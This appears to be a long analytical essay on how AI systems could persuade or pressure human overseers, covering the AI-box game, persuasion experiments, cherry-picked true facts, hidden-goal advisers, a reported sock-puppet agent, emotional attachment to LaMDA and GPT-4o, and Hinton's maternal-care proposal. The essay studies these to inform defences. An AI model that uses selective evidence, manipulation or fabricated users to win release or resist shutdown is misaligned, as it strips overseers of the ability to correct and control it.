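In 2002 Yudkowsky was arguing online with people who thought a confined AI would be safe because nothing it said could make them release it. He offered to test this by playing the AI in a private text chat. The other player, the gatekeeper, could decide beforehand never to release the AI, and would receive $10 for holding out for at least two hours. Yudkowsky won that game in March and another, with $20 at stake, in July.

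After the second game, Yudkowsky published rules for later ones. The gatekeeper must keep talking until time runs out but may resist in any way, even by being illogical or dropping out of character. Only a voluntary release counts, so the AI's player cannot win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the necessary words. The AI's player may not bribe or threaten the gatekeeper outside the game, but decides the result of every test within the game. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI's player can announce one, and both must assume that it works. The gatekeeper must decide alone, without consulting real friends.

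Neither player may reveal anything except the result. Yudkowsky insisted on secrecy because people who read a transcript could tell themselves they would never have fallen for it. He later played three more games for much higher stakes, winning the first and losing the other two. In all, he reportedly persuaded three of five gatekeepers.

If the reports are true, even one release disproves the claim that nobody could persuade a determined gatekeeper to release the AI. They are weak evidence of how often it would happen. Three wins in five games are consistent with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent, and that range assumes randomly chosen gatekeepers, whereas these were volunteers from a small online community interested in AI. Without transcripts, outsiders cannot tell whether a gatekeeper was persuaded by an argument, became curious about what would happen, or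 wanted to publicise a danger he already believed in. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

Both of Yudkowsky's losses came in games with high stakes. The gatekeeper who gave in during the third game had tried to ignore the money. He later wrote that people with a real motive to win would probably hold out, and he still supports confining AI systems. A gatekeeper who risks nothing by yielding is a poor model of an engineer who could lose her job or endanger patients. But a real AI could offer real benefits, which the game's rules forbid, and it might be far more persuasive than Yudkowsky. The game also removes the gatekeeper's best protections, since he cannot run a test he trusts, ask a colleague or wait until morning. It therefore tests a lone operator and provides little evidence about institutions.

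Another player, Tuxedage, calls winning as the AI "ridiculously easy" in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, but had only three wins and three losses by the end of 2013. One list of tips for playing the AI recommends flattering the gatekeeper, gaining his sympathy and, where it helps, insulting him. One of Tuxedage's opponents held out but found the experience emotionally wrecking. If AI persuasion typically relied on such tactics, an overseer could protect herself by learning to recognise emotional pressure.

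### If the better argument always wins

The gatekeepers in Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments could refuse without giving a reason. An overseer who always follows the better argument has given up that option, so whoever argues best decides what she does on questions she cannot check.

An overseer who can be argued out of a decision is safe only if false conclusions are much harder to argue for than true ones. This is the case in some fields; for example, nobody, however eloquent, can produce two smaller whole numbers that multiply to give a prime. For other questions, researchers can measure the difference by telling an AI to defend true and false answers and counting how often it convinces people of each.

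*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser who defended an assigned answer. To measure the effect of truth alone, the researchers looked at conversations in which participants could not have inferred the answer from the adviser's earlier record. In these conversations, AI advisers convinced people who had disagreed with them 81 percent of the time when the adviser was right and 71 percent when it was wrong.

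Suppose an adviser is as likely to be wrong as right, and it convinces a listener. On these figures, the chance that it is right rises only from 50 percent to about 53 percent (0.81 ÷ (0.81 + 0.71)).

Jones and colleagues estimate that the advantage of truth grew with people's confidence in their first answer, from about 1 percentage point at 50 percent confidence to 17 points at 90 percent. Most of that increase came from people who were confident in a correct answer and hard to talk out of it. Argument therefore favors the truth most when the listener already knows the answer, and an overseer far less capable than the AI often will not know it.

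### Five true facts

A system can mislead an overseer without making a false statement. Suppose the hospital's agent tries to convince the engineer that it can operate safely without a certain restriction, and she thinks this is only 10 percent likely to be true. The agent gives her five true facts that are independent of one another, each twice as likely to turn up if the agent's claim is true as if it is false.

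She starts with odds of 1 to 9. Each fact doubles the odds, so the five facts together multiply them by 32. The odds become 32 to 9, a probability of 32/41, or about 78 percent.

Her calculation is correct if those were the only relevant facts or if they were picked at random. It is wrong if the agent searched for facts that would help its case. She should then compare how likely the agent was to find five such facts if the claim is true and if it is false. Suppose each relevant fact has a two-thirds chance of supporting a true claim and a one-third chance of supporting a false one, and the agent presents five supporting facts whenever it can find them and never mentions the rest.

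| Relevant facts the agent could choose from | Chance of finding five that support a true claim | Chance of finding five that support a false claim | What she should believe afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.2% | 0.4% | 78% |
| 10 | 92.3% | 21.3% | 32% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 84.8% | 12% |

With 20 facts to choose from, the agent could nearly always make its case whether or not the claim was true, so the case is hardly evidence. Checking the five facts doesn't help the engineer, because they are all true. She needs to learn about the 15 facts the agent left out. If those all counted against the claim, the probability that it was true would be about 1 in 9,000. She could ask for a random selection of facts, or give a second system a reason to look for opposing ones, as debate is meant to do.

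### What moves people in conversation

Large experiments suggest that AI systems persuade people mainly by supplying facts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models, which was assigned to persuade them of a particular position. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

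The researchers gave the models one of eight instructions. A basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, while one to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Two techniques that campaigners value, moral reframing (tying a position to the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's experiences), did worse than the basic instruction. Personalization, meaning that the model knew the participant's views or background, added less than half a point.

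The format mattered more, with a conversation persuading people 41 to 52 percent more than a 200-word message from the same model. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36 to 42 percent of the original effect.

Models that made more checkable claims were more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. But the methods that raised persuasion also tended to lower accuracy. Across all conversations, 81 percent of claims were accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The errors seem to come from making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A filter that removed every false claim might therefore leave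 much of the persuasive effect.

Persuasiveness also depends on more than general ability. The researchers trained a separate model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and used it to choose among a small open model's possible replies. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a far larger commercial model. Limiting the capability gap, as OpenAI proposes, would not by itself limit how persuasive a system can be.

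Models use facts and arguments even when nobody has asked them to persuade. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) audited 6,000 simulated conversations for persuasive techniques in everyday advice on marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge. Appeals to logic appeared in 68.9 percent of the models' turns but only 22.6 percent of human replies to the same questions on Reddit. The human replies relied more on negative emotions, such as fear or guilt, and on personal stories.

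The audit measured persuasive style, not its effect on people, because no real users took part. It also defined persuasion so broadly that all but three of 7,657 model turns contained some persuasive technique. The mix of techniques varied by subject, with encouragement appearing in 53.1 percent of turns in conversations about mental health, compared with 19.6 percent overall.

### AI against human persuaders

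Until recently it was unclear whether AI systems persuade better than people do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* pooled the earlier research in December 2025 and found no consistent difference, though interactive conversations worked better than single messages. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes an August 2025 experiment in which all four chatbots changed opinions on immigration more than short videos of human advocates did. The chatbots had an advantage in that comparison because a video cannot answer questions.

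Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave the human persuaders a much better chance. They included the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional fundraisers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters picked the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters, 5.6 points more than the tournament's best and 5.9 points more than the fundraisers. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children, those who had talked to an AI gave about 15 pence more than those who had talked to a professional fundraiser.

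The debaters then studied the AI that had beaten them, including what it would have written at any point in their own conversations, but they improved only slightly. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better or worse than the coached debaters.

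Many weak facts, selected to support a claim, can add up to a strong case. Suppose each of 37 facts is only 10 percent more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. One such fact should barely change a listener's mind, but if she takes all 37 at face value, she multiplies her odds by 1.1<sup>37</sup>, or about 34, slightly more than if she had heard five facts that each double the odds. People in the experiments may not have reasoned this way, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether each claim adds a little or a long list just looks like a strong case. Participants were also poor at noticing errors. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they felt their partner had lied.

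Distrust of emotional appeals is therefore a poor defence. An overseer who watches for threats, tears and sales talk may be less wary of a long, courteous and well-documented argument, which is the kind that persuaded people most.

Emotion still plays some part. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the technique most closely linked with success. When an AI adviser flattered the participant in its first message, its odds of success were about 2.5 times as high, although the researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause. But flattery isn't necessary. GPT-5 flattered people in only 8 percent of comparable conversations, against 40 percent for the earlier GPT-4.5, and it still convinced them 83 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for human advisers.

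### From survey participants to overseers

None of these experiments tested trained overseers with a duty to refuse. The participants were students and paid volunteers. Nobody had told them to hold a position, and changing their minds caused no harm. Shifting someone's view of housing policy by ten points on an opinion scale is also much easier than getting them to authorise something forbidden. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Such fading helps people who have months to reconsider, such as voters, but not an engineer whose approval takes effect the same night.

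Some differences would make overseers easier to persuade than survey participants. An overseer may work with the same system for years and see it proved right again and again. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants were more likely to be persuaded by an AI that had been right before. For the last of five conversations, the researchers chose a question that the participant had answered correctly and with high confidence, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. In the group where the AI had been right in all four earlier conversations and participants had seen the correct answers, 67 percent gave up their correct answer. Where the AI had been wrong all four times, 21 percent did.

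Among other participants, who never learned the correct answers, an AI that had always been wrong persuaded 48 percent and one that had always been right persuaded 38 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. People learned which advisers to trust only when they were told the correct answers soon afterwards. But that feedback also led them to trust a reliable adviser the one time it misled them. A system that behaved well for years in order to win one important argument would benefit from that trust. Participants who recognised that an adviser was often wrong could not tell whether it was making mistakes or trying to mislead them.

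*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to an overseer's job. It asked 120 people to make decisions with an AI's help, such as which candidate to hire or how much of their computer a coding agent could use. In some conversations the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting access to all of the user's personal files. People made the choice that served the hidden goal 65.4 percent of the time, though some might have done so without any persuasion. Real overseers also decide how much access to give a coding agent, but these participants had no training and no real files at risk.

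### Defences that do not require winning the argument

Wachowiak and colleagues also tested a defence. A second model, the warden, read the conversation and sent the user private warnings of possible manipulation, but could not block anything. The hidden goal then succeeded only 30.4 percent of the time, even though the warden was weaker than the model it was watching. The warden also made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to follow good advice from honest AI advisers. In the file-access task, this drop overstates the harm, because users who refused an honest request for a whole folder usually offered to upload the particular files the agent needed. Similarly, an overseer who cannot judge a request can often grant a smaller permission that she is able to judge.

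Training people has a similar mix of benefits and drawbacks. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes a course in which people play the part of an AI model going through training. Afterwards AI systems persuaded them less often, whether by legitimate means or by manipulation, so the course made them more resistant but no better at telling the two apart. That may be acceptable for someone whose main duty is to refuse, but a doctor who became equally resistant to correct diagnoses would harm patients.

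A hospital could also limit how much its agent may send to the person deciding, and how fast. The experiment with the slowed-down AI suggests that this would remove the advantage of volume. The agent would still be as persuasive as a coached champion debater. A short case also leaves out more facts than a long one, so the engineer would need some way to ask about the missing ones.

The most general defence is for the overseer to discount any argument she cannot check. This is rational, because an argument supports a claim only to the extent that it would be harder to make if the claim were false. Suppose that releasing an unsafe system would do 1,000 times as much harm as releasing a safe one would do good. Release is then worthwhile only if the odds that the system is safe are better than 1,000 to 1. An overseer who starts out 90 percent sure that it is safe puts the odds at 9 to 1, so to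 release it she needs evidence that is more than 111 times as likely to appear if the system is safe as if it is not.

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, a convincing argument was only 1.14 times as likely to accompany a true answer as a false one (0.81 ÷ 0.71). Evidence that weak could not justify release. An overseer who has done this calculation can admit that she has no answer to the system's case and still refuse, because she knows the case is weak evidence. This answers part of the better-reasoner argument, because people who decide by reasons can have a good reason not to follow the best argument they hear.

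For routine decisions the same calculation gives a different result. If the harm from approving a bad repair is only five times the benefit of approving a good one, an overseer who is 90 percent sure a repair is good has better odds than she needs to approve it. Refusing every argument she could not check would then block a lot of useful work. Discounting such arguments makes most sense for rare decisions that could do large, permanent harm.

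An overseer who ignores all arguments could also never discover that her refusal was mistaken. She needs to stay open to evidence that doesn't depend on the system's eloquence, such as a test run by outsiders or the opinion of a colleague who has not read the system's case. A commenter on *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, one player's account of losing as the AI, says that with a real AI he would sleep on its proposals and ask other clever people about them, which the game's rules do not allow. Waiting gives the overseer time to ask what the system left out, and a colleague may notice what she missed.

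Another commenter said that, as gatekeeper, he would answer every offer by saying that it might well be true but he would not release the AI either way. He expected to be bored for two hours. This reply is easy to give, but the gatekeeper has to keep meaning it while a skilled opponent argues that he should make an exception this time.

### Feelings that hold a person to a decision

Emotion might help an overseer keep to a decision. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that feelings such as anger, guilt and loyalty hold people to commitments they would abandon if they acted on calculation alone, and that people often do better as a result.

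In one of his examples, Jones owns a $200 briefcase that Smith would like to steal. Jones could get it back by going to court, but he would lose $300 in earnings. If Jones considers only the money, he will let the theft go, and Smith, knowing this, will take the briefcase. But if Smith knows that a theft would make Jones angry enough to go to court whatever the cost, he will leave the briefcase alone. Acting on his anger would cost Jones $100 more than the briefcase is worth, but because Smith can predict the anger, Jones never has to act on it.

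The engineer on the night shift is in a similar position if she has promised her colleagues never to open the live network alone. If she recalculates each time the agent asks, the agent can influence the result, especially since it supplies most of the figures. But if she would be ashamed to break the promise, she may refuse even when the figures seem to favour approval. Her shame keeps her to a decision she reached earlier by reasoning, when nobody was arguing with her. This is different from the role of unease about a request, which can help her detect danger.

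Frank's idea has limits as a safeguard. Anger protects Jones because Smith can see it and has something to lose. An AI that can send requests all night with almost no effort may keep trying even if it expects the engineer to refuse. Jones needs to get angry only once, while the engineer would have to feel as much shame on the hundredth night as on the first. A written rule doesn't depend on how strongly someone feels each night, although institutions can also come under pressure to change their rules.

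Feelings also hold people to whatever they care about. The engineer may feel guilty about patients whose data remain exposed while she waits for a second signature, and affection for the agent could lead her to side with it. Shame about breaking a promise protects the network only if she made the right promise, and as long as the shame is stronger than these other feelings. Frank's argument therefore gives emotion a supporting role. People have to use reason to choose the commitment, and someone has to check occasionally that it still makes sense.

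### Pressure from real benefits

An overseer may face strong pressure to release a system that has never manipulated anyone. In a story that circulated on a mailing list in 2001, people visit a confined superintelligence one at a time. One leaves with tips that make him rich, another with advice that saves her marriage, and another with the formula for a drug that cures schizophrenia. The machine never asks to be freed, but its visitors ask on its behalf because they want more of its help and want other people to have it too.

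None of the defences against persuasion would help much. Checking the claimed benefits would confirm them, because they are real. A warden watching for manipulation would find none. An engineer who could not be persuaded would still answer to a board, and the board would face pressure from patients, shareholders and ministers.

The benefits a machine provides are poor evidence that it is safe to release. A machine with good aims would produce a cure for schizophrenia, and so would one with bad aims, to persuade people to release it. The cure shows that the machine is capable, and misjudging the aims of a more capable machine is more dangerous.

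The benefits change what is at stake. If they made a right release ten times as valuable, a wrong one would do 100 times as much harm as a right one would do good, instead of 1,000 times. Odds of 100 to 1 that release was right would then be enough to justify it. An overseer who still required odds of 1,000 to 1 would be ignoring a good reason, and people might die of diseases that the machine could have cured. She can reduce that loss by letting the machine work on particular problems and having experts test each result before anyone uses it. This is slower than release, and people waiting for a cure have good reason to object to the delay.

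## Emotional bonds between people and AI systems

People may resist restrictions on an AI system simply because they have grown fond of it, even if it has never improved their health or made them richer. An overseer who wants to limit or withdraw the system then faces pressure from people who would miss it. Hinton hopes that if developers can build AI that cares for people, that bond could protect them. In both cases, people have to judge whether an AI that seems to have feelings really has them.

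### The engineer who found LaMDA a lawyer

People can become attached to an AI system even if it isn't highly capable. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that mostly rephrased people's statements as questions. His secretary had watched him build it, but after a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room.

In 2021 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine began testing whether LaMDA, the company's system for generating conversation, used discriminatory language. LaMDA produced statements about its feelings, including a deep fear of being turned off, and Lemoine concluded that it was a person. He asked Google to get LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it and, as The Washington Post reported in June 2022, invited a lawyer to represent it. Google replied that its ethicists and technologists had reviewed his evidence, which did not support his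 claim. The company put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and fired him in July.

LaMDA had learned from human writing, in which characters often fear death, so it would probably have produced such statements whether or not it felt anything. Lemoine was one of LaMDA's overseers because he was looking for faults in it, and granting his request would have let LaMDA veto its own testing. Google could refuse because other people who did not share his attachment had also looked at the evidence. Refusing would be much harder for a company if most of its staff or customers felt as Lemoine did.

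### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed the older model GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many people had come to rely on GPT-4o's warm manner, and some said they had lost a friend or a partner. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to restore it for paying customers. He said people seemed more attached to particular AI models than to earlier kinds of technology.

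In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day. ChatGPT is so widely used that this could still mean several hundred thousand people. Users protested and signed petitions again, but this time OpenAI went ahead, although it let some business customers keep the model in custom chatbots until April. By then it had given its newer models settings for warmth and enthusiasm, partly in response to what GPT-4o's users said they missed.

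In *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"* (2026), Huiqian Lai examined 1,482 social media posts from the first protest over GPT-4o. Some people had built their work around it, and others treated it as a companion. Lai found that losing the choice of model helped turn their private grievances into a collective demand for rights.

The protests show that users' attachment can quickly reverse a developer's decision. They are weaker evidence that attachment would stop a developer from withdrawing a dangerous system, because OpenAI had not said that GPT-4o posed an urgent danger and had commercial reasons to please its customers. Two weeks' notice and a warmer replacement probably made the second withdrawal easier. But the first protest kept the model available for six more months, which could be too long for an out-of-control system.

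Users may also be most attached to the quality that overseers want to correct. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o because it made the model flatter people excessively. Someone who enjoys being agreed with will feel such a correction as a loss. A hospital that expects patients to become attached to its agent could tell them from the start that the agent may be withdrawn at any time, and could keep another service ready.

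### How many people become attached

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Among 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people.

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also ran a randomised trial, which Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues describe in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and the participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three formats (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or on any subject). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence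 on the chatbot and problematic use, such as being unable to cut down.

At first the voice versions seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text did, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than conversations on any subject. In every group, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more, and see less of other people.

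This last result does not show that heavy use makes people lonely. The researchers assigned the format and subject at random, but participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, and lonely people may have chosen to talk longer. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Participants averaged just over five minutes a day, so the trial is weak evidence about someone who has talked to the same companion every evening for two years.

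A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025), used software to search more than three million conversations for emotional content and surveyed more than 4,000 users. Most conversations contained little emotional content, and a small group of people accounted for a large share of the most emotional ones. Attachment therefore seems uncommon, but the protests over GPT-4o show that an attached minority can influence a company.

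### Apps that discourage people from leaving

Some companies profit from users' attachment to AI. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner. In more than a third of cases, the app responded with an emotional tactic, such as suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, hinting at something the user would miss, or expressing hurt at being left alone. One of the six, an app devoted to wellbeing, never did this, so companion apps can work without such tactics.

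The researchers then tested the tactics on 3,300 American adults. The most effective tactics increased activity after people had said goodbye by a factor of up to 14. Curiosity and anger explained the increase, not enjoyment. People who felt manipulated were also more inclined to stop using the app, so the company may lose customers by using tactics that prolong a conversation.

An AI system can encourage emotional bonds without wanting company. If a developer rewards it for keeping people in conversation, training will favour whatever keeps them there, including making them feel guilty. Getting users to send a few extra messages is a much smaller effect than getting them to campaign to save a system, but the same reward could produce systems that users are unwilling to see withdrawn.

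An overseer also can't assume that every plea comes from a person. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that during a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude invented a user to put social pressure on a software maintainer. If a hospital received 5,000 messages asking it to keep its agent running, it would first need to find out how many came from patients.

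### The risk of too much sympathy and of too little

In August 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, warned about what he calls seemingly conscious AI in his essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*. He argues that developers could soon combine fluent language, long memory, an empathetic personality and claims of inner experience into a system that convinces people it is conscious. He sees no evidence that any present system is conscious, but he worries that many people will believe it anyway and campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. He wants developers to avoid creating the impression of consciousness.

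If a court accepted that an AI system had a right to continue existing, its overseers might need the court's permission to switch it off, and might not get it in time. Suleyman's advice is easiest to defend for features that add nothing useful, such as a chatbot saying it missed its user.

People who feel sympathy for an AI system may sometimes be responding to something real. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have interests of their own. Such systems would have moral standing, meaning that people could wrong them. The paper does not claim that any system already has moral standing, but it urges developers to start looking for evidence. If developers train every system to deny having feelings, they may prevent one that has them from saying so.

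Hinton goes further and believes AIs are already conscious. In an interview published as TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he gives the example of a robot that points to the wrong place when asked to point at an object, because a prism has been secretly put in front of its camera. When told about the prism, the robot replies that the object is straight ahead but that it had the subjective experience of seeing it off to one side. Hinton argues that the robot would be using "subjective experience" exactly as people do, to describe what the world would have to be like for its perception to be correct.

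The example shows that a machine could use the phrase properly, but not that anything can feel bad to the machine, which matters more to whether switching it off would wrong it. Hinton also points out that current systems deny being conscious because they learned from people who say AI systems are not conscious, and because companies train them to. That makes their denials poor evidence, and LaMDA's claim to have feelings was poor evidence for the same reason. *Hinton吹哨了* (听雨, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Hinton added that he seldom mentions his belief because it makes people resist his safety warnings.

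Because there is so little evidence about whether AI systems can suffer, both sympathizing with them and dismissing that sympathy are risky. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a certain model can suffer, and its developer runs a million copies. The copies are so alike that probably all of them can suffer or none can. The developer therefore has a 1 percent chance of wronging a million beings, and otherwise wrongs none. It must weigh this risk against the harm people could suffer if misplaced pity led it to leave a dangerous system running.

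Developers can reduce both risks by storing a system instead of deleting it. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers produced by training that define a model) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. An overseer can then stop a model without destroying it, and someone can later reverse the decision if evidence of moral standing appears. A user who has lost a companion would still be unable to talk to it, and thieves could steal the stored weights. But storage lets an overseer act on a suspicion of danger without first settling whether machines have feelings.

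### Hinton's case for maternal care

Hinton first proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. His argument, as he set it out there and in the TMTPost interview, has these steps:

1. A capable agent will try to survive and to gain control, because both help it to achieve almost any other goal.
2. People cannot dominate a system that is much more intelligent than they are.
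3. A baby and its mother are the only known case of a much less intelligent being controlling a much more intelligent one.
4. The baby succeeds because evolution made its mother care about it.
5. Developers can build similar care into AI, and an AI that cared about people would not choose to stop caring.
6. They should therefore aim for AI that cares more about people than about itself.

The first two steps repeat the capability argument, which Hinton accepts. According to midian182 in *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, he told the conference that the machines would be "much smarter than us" and would find ways around any attempt to keep people dominant. He also thinks a machine could persuade the person in charge of an off switch not to use it. His new conclusion is that people should give up on dominance and try to influence what the machine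 wants.

The claim that mother and baby are the only example is too strong. A fungus with no brain can make an infected ant climb a plant and grip it until it dies, which is control without any care. But people can't use this as a model, because the fungus evolved alongside ants for millions of years. Field reports that in November 2026 Hinton made the more cautious claim that "there are not many examples in nature", and compared human oversight of a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult. The proposal requires care that people can build and rely on, whether or not the example is unique.

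Mothers' care is more conditional than Hinton suggests. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy showed in *Mother Nature* (1999) that human mothers have often abandoned infants when food was scarce or nobody would help raise them. Care can also go to the wrong recipient. A cuckoo chick in a reed warbler's nest sounds like a whole brood of hungry warblers, and the adult warblers work hard to feed it. A machine that learned to respond to signs of human need could similarly serve anyone or anything that produced those signs.

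### Whether a machine could be built to care

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called Hinton's idea a simplified version of his own. He would build AI so that it can act only to complete the objectives people give it, within limits fixed in its design. The two most important would be submission to humans and empathy, alongside many simpler ones, such as not running people over. midian182 reports that LeCun compares these limits to animals' drives.

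LeCun's plan differs from Hinton's more than he implies, because it would keep people in charge if engineers could build it. But submission and empathy can conflict. If a patient orders a robot nurse to stop a treatment that will save his life, submission requires it to stop, while empathy may require it to continue. Someone has to decide in advance which limit takes priority, and whose orders count when a patient and a doctor disagree. Engineers would also have to define submission and empathy precisely enough for a machine.

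Boran (2026) reports in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles* that the Canadian philosopher Paul Thagard doubts a machine can have maternal care. In people, such care depends on hormones, bodies and neural mechanisms that computers lack. A machine could at best simulate care, which would not guarantee how the machine behaves when its incentives change. Thagard concludes that governments would do better to regulate AI.

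A machine's lack of hormones does not by itself prove that it cannot care for people reliably, just as an aeroplane's lack of feathers does not stop it from flying. Thagard's objection is more persuasive as a point about evidence. People trust mothers because they know how mothers have behaved over many generations, and because mothers share a biology shaped by what helped children to survive, whereas nobody has a comparable record for a new kind of machine.

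Hinton himself gave a reason to doubt displays of care. He said in November 2026 that producing answers people like is not the same as pursuing the goals they intended. Developers usually make chatbots helpful by rewarding answers that people rate highly. A chatbot trained this way would seem caring whether it cared or had only learned that warmth earns high ratings. People who feel cared for by a chatbot, as many of GPT-4o's users did, have therefore learned very little about its aims.

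Entrepreneur reports that Hinton has said he does not know how to build maternal instincts technically. In spring 2026 he called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*. Step 5 of his argument is therefore still a hope rather than a method. It is a fair reason to fund research, but gives little reason to build a superintelligence before that research succeeds.

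### What a baby controls

A baby can wake its mother at night and get her to feed it. It also cries when a nurse vaccinates it, but its mother holds it still because she cares about it and knows something it doesn't. The baby can get her attention, but she decides what is good for it.

In the sense of control defined at the start, the hospital has far more control over its agent than a baby has over its mother.

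| Part of control | Hospital and agent | Baby and mother |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Staff choose the agent's tasks | Crying gets her attention, but she chooses what to do |
| Correct | Staff can undo a repair and change the instructions | The baby cannot tell when she is mistaken |
| Stop | Staff can shut the agent down | The baby cannot dismiss her |

Hinton seems to accept the last row. Boran quotes him as saying that an assistant is someone you can fire but "you can't fire your mother". *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that he said in September 2026 that a very benevolent superintelligence would push people aside only when its task required it, but that "a lot of the time it just will take control away from us". He expects this because taking control would be the way to get things done. His proposal is therefore a form of alignment, and if it succeeded,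 people could be safe and well treated without being in control.

Some people might accept that bargain, especially if they thought the alternative was extinction. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li rejects it. She called Hinton's idea "the wrong way to frame it", according to TMTPost's *'Godfather of AI' Warns Superintelligence May Wipe Out Humanity*, and wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency. A parent's authority over a child is easier to accept because the child will grow up and make its own decisions, whereas people would never catch up with a superintelligent mother. On a slide quoted by BetaKit, Hinton hoped that the AI would want people to realise "their full but rather limited potential".

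The biologist Robert Trivers explained in 1974 why even a devoted mother disagrees with her children. She is equally related to all of them, while each child is twice as closely related to itself as to a full sibling. Suppose another month of nursing would benefit a baby by 10 units but harm its future siblings by 15. Natural selection favours a mother who stops, because 15 is more than 10. But it favours a baby who demands more, because its siblings' loss counts only half as much for it, or 7.5. The mother usually gets her way, and her decision may be fair to the whole family.

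An AI that cared for eight billion people would have to make such decisions constantly. Hinton objects to the usual idea of alignment because people's values conflict, and compares it to drawing a line parallel to two lines at right angles. His own proposal has the same problem. If two countries claim the same river, an AI that loves both would still have to choose how to divide the water, and neither country could overrule it.

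Boran also objects that Hinton treats self-sacrifice as natural to women. If Hinton is right that AIs are conscious, developers would need to justify creating beings that can be wronged and designing them to put their own interests last.

### Care that cannot be corrected

In Hinton's analogy, people would first design the mother, as evolution did, and then be her babies. Evolution produced maternal care through an enormous number of births and deaths, and one bad mother never endangered the whole species. Developers can use trial and error on weak systems, but not on one that could take over. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Hinton as saying in October 2026, "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance".

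Much therefore depends on whether the care would last. Hinton argues that a machine able to rewrite its own code would keep its concern for people, just as most mothers would refuse to switch off their maternal instincts because their babies would suffer. The argument is reasonable, but it applies equally to mistaken aims, so designers have to get a system's aims right more exactly beforehand if it will hold on to them firmly. Suppose developers meant to make a machine care about people's wellbeing but accidentally made it care about keeping them free of distress. The machine might prefer to sedate people, and it would resist any correction because a corrected machine would leave them more distressed.

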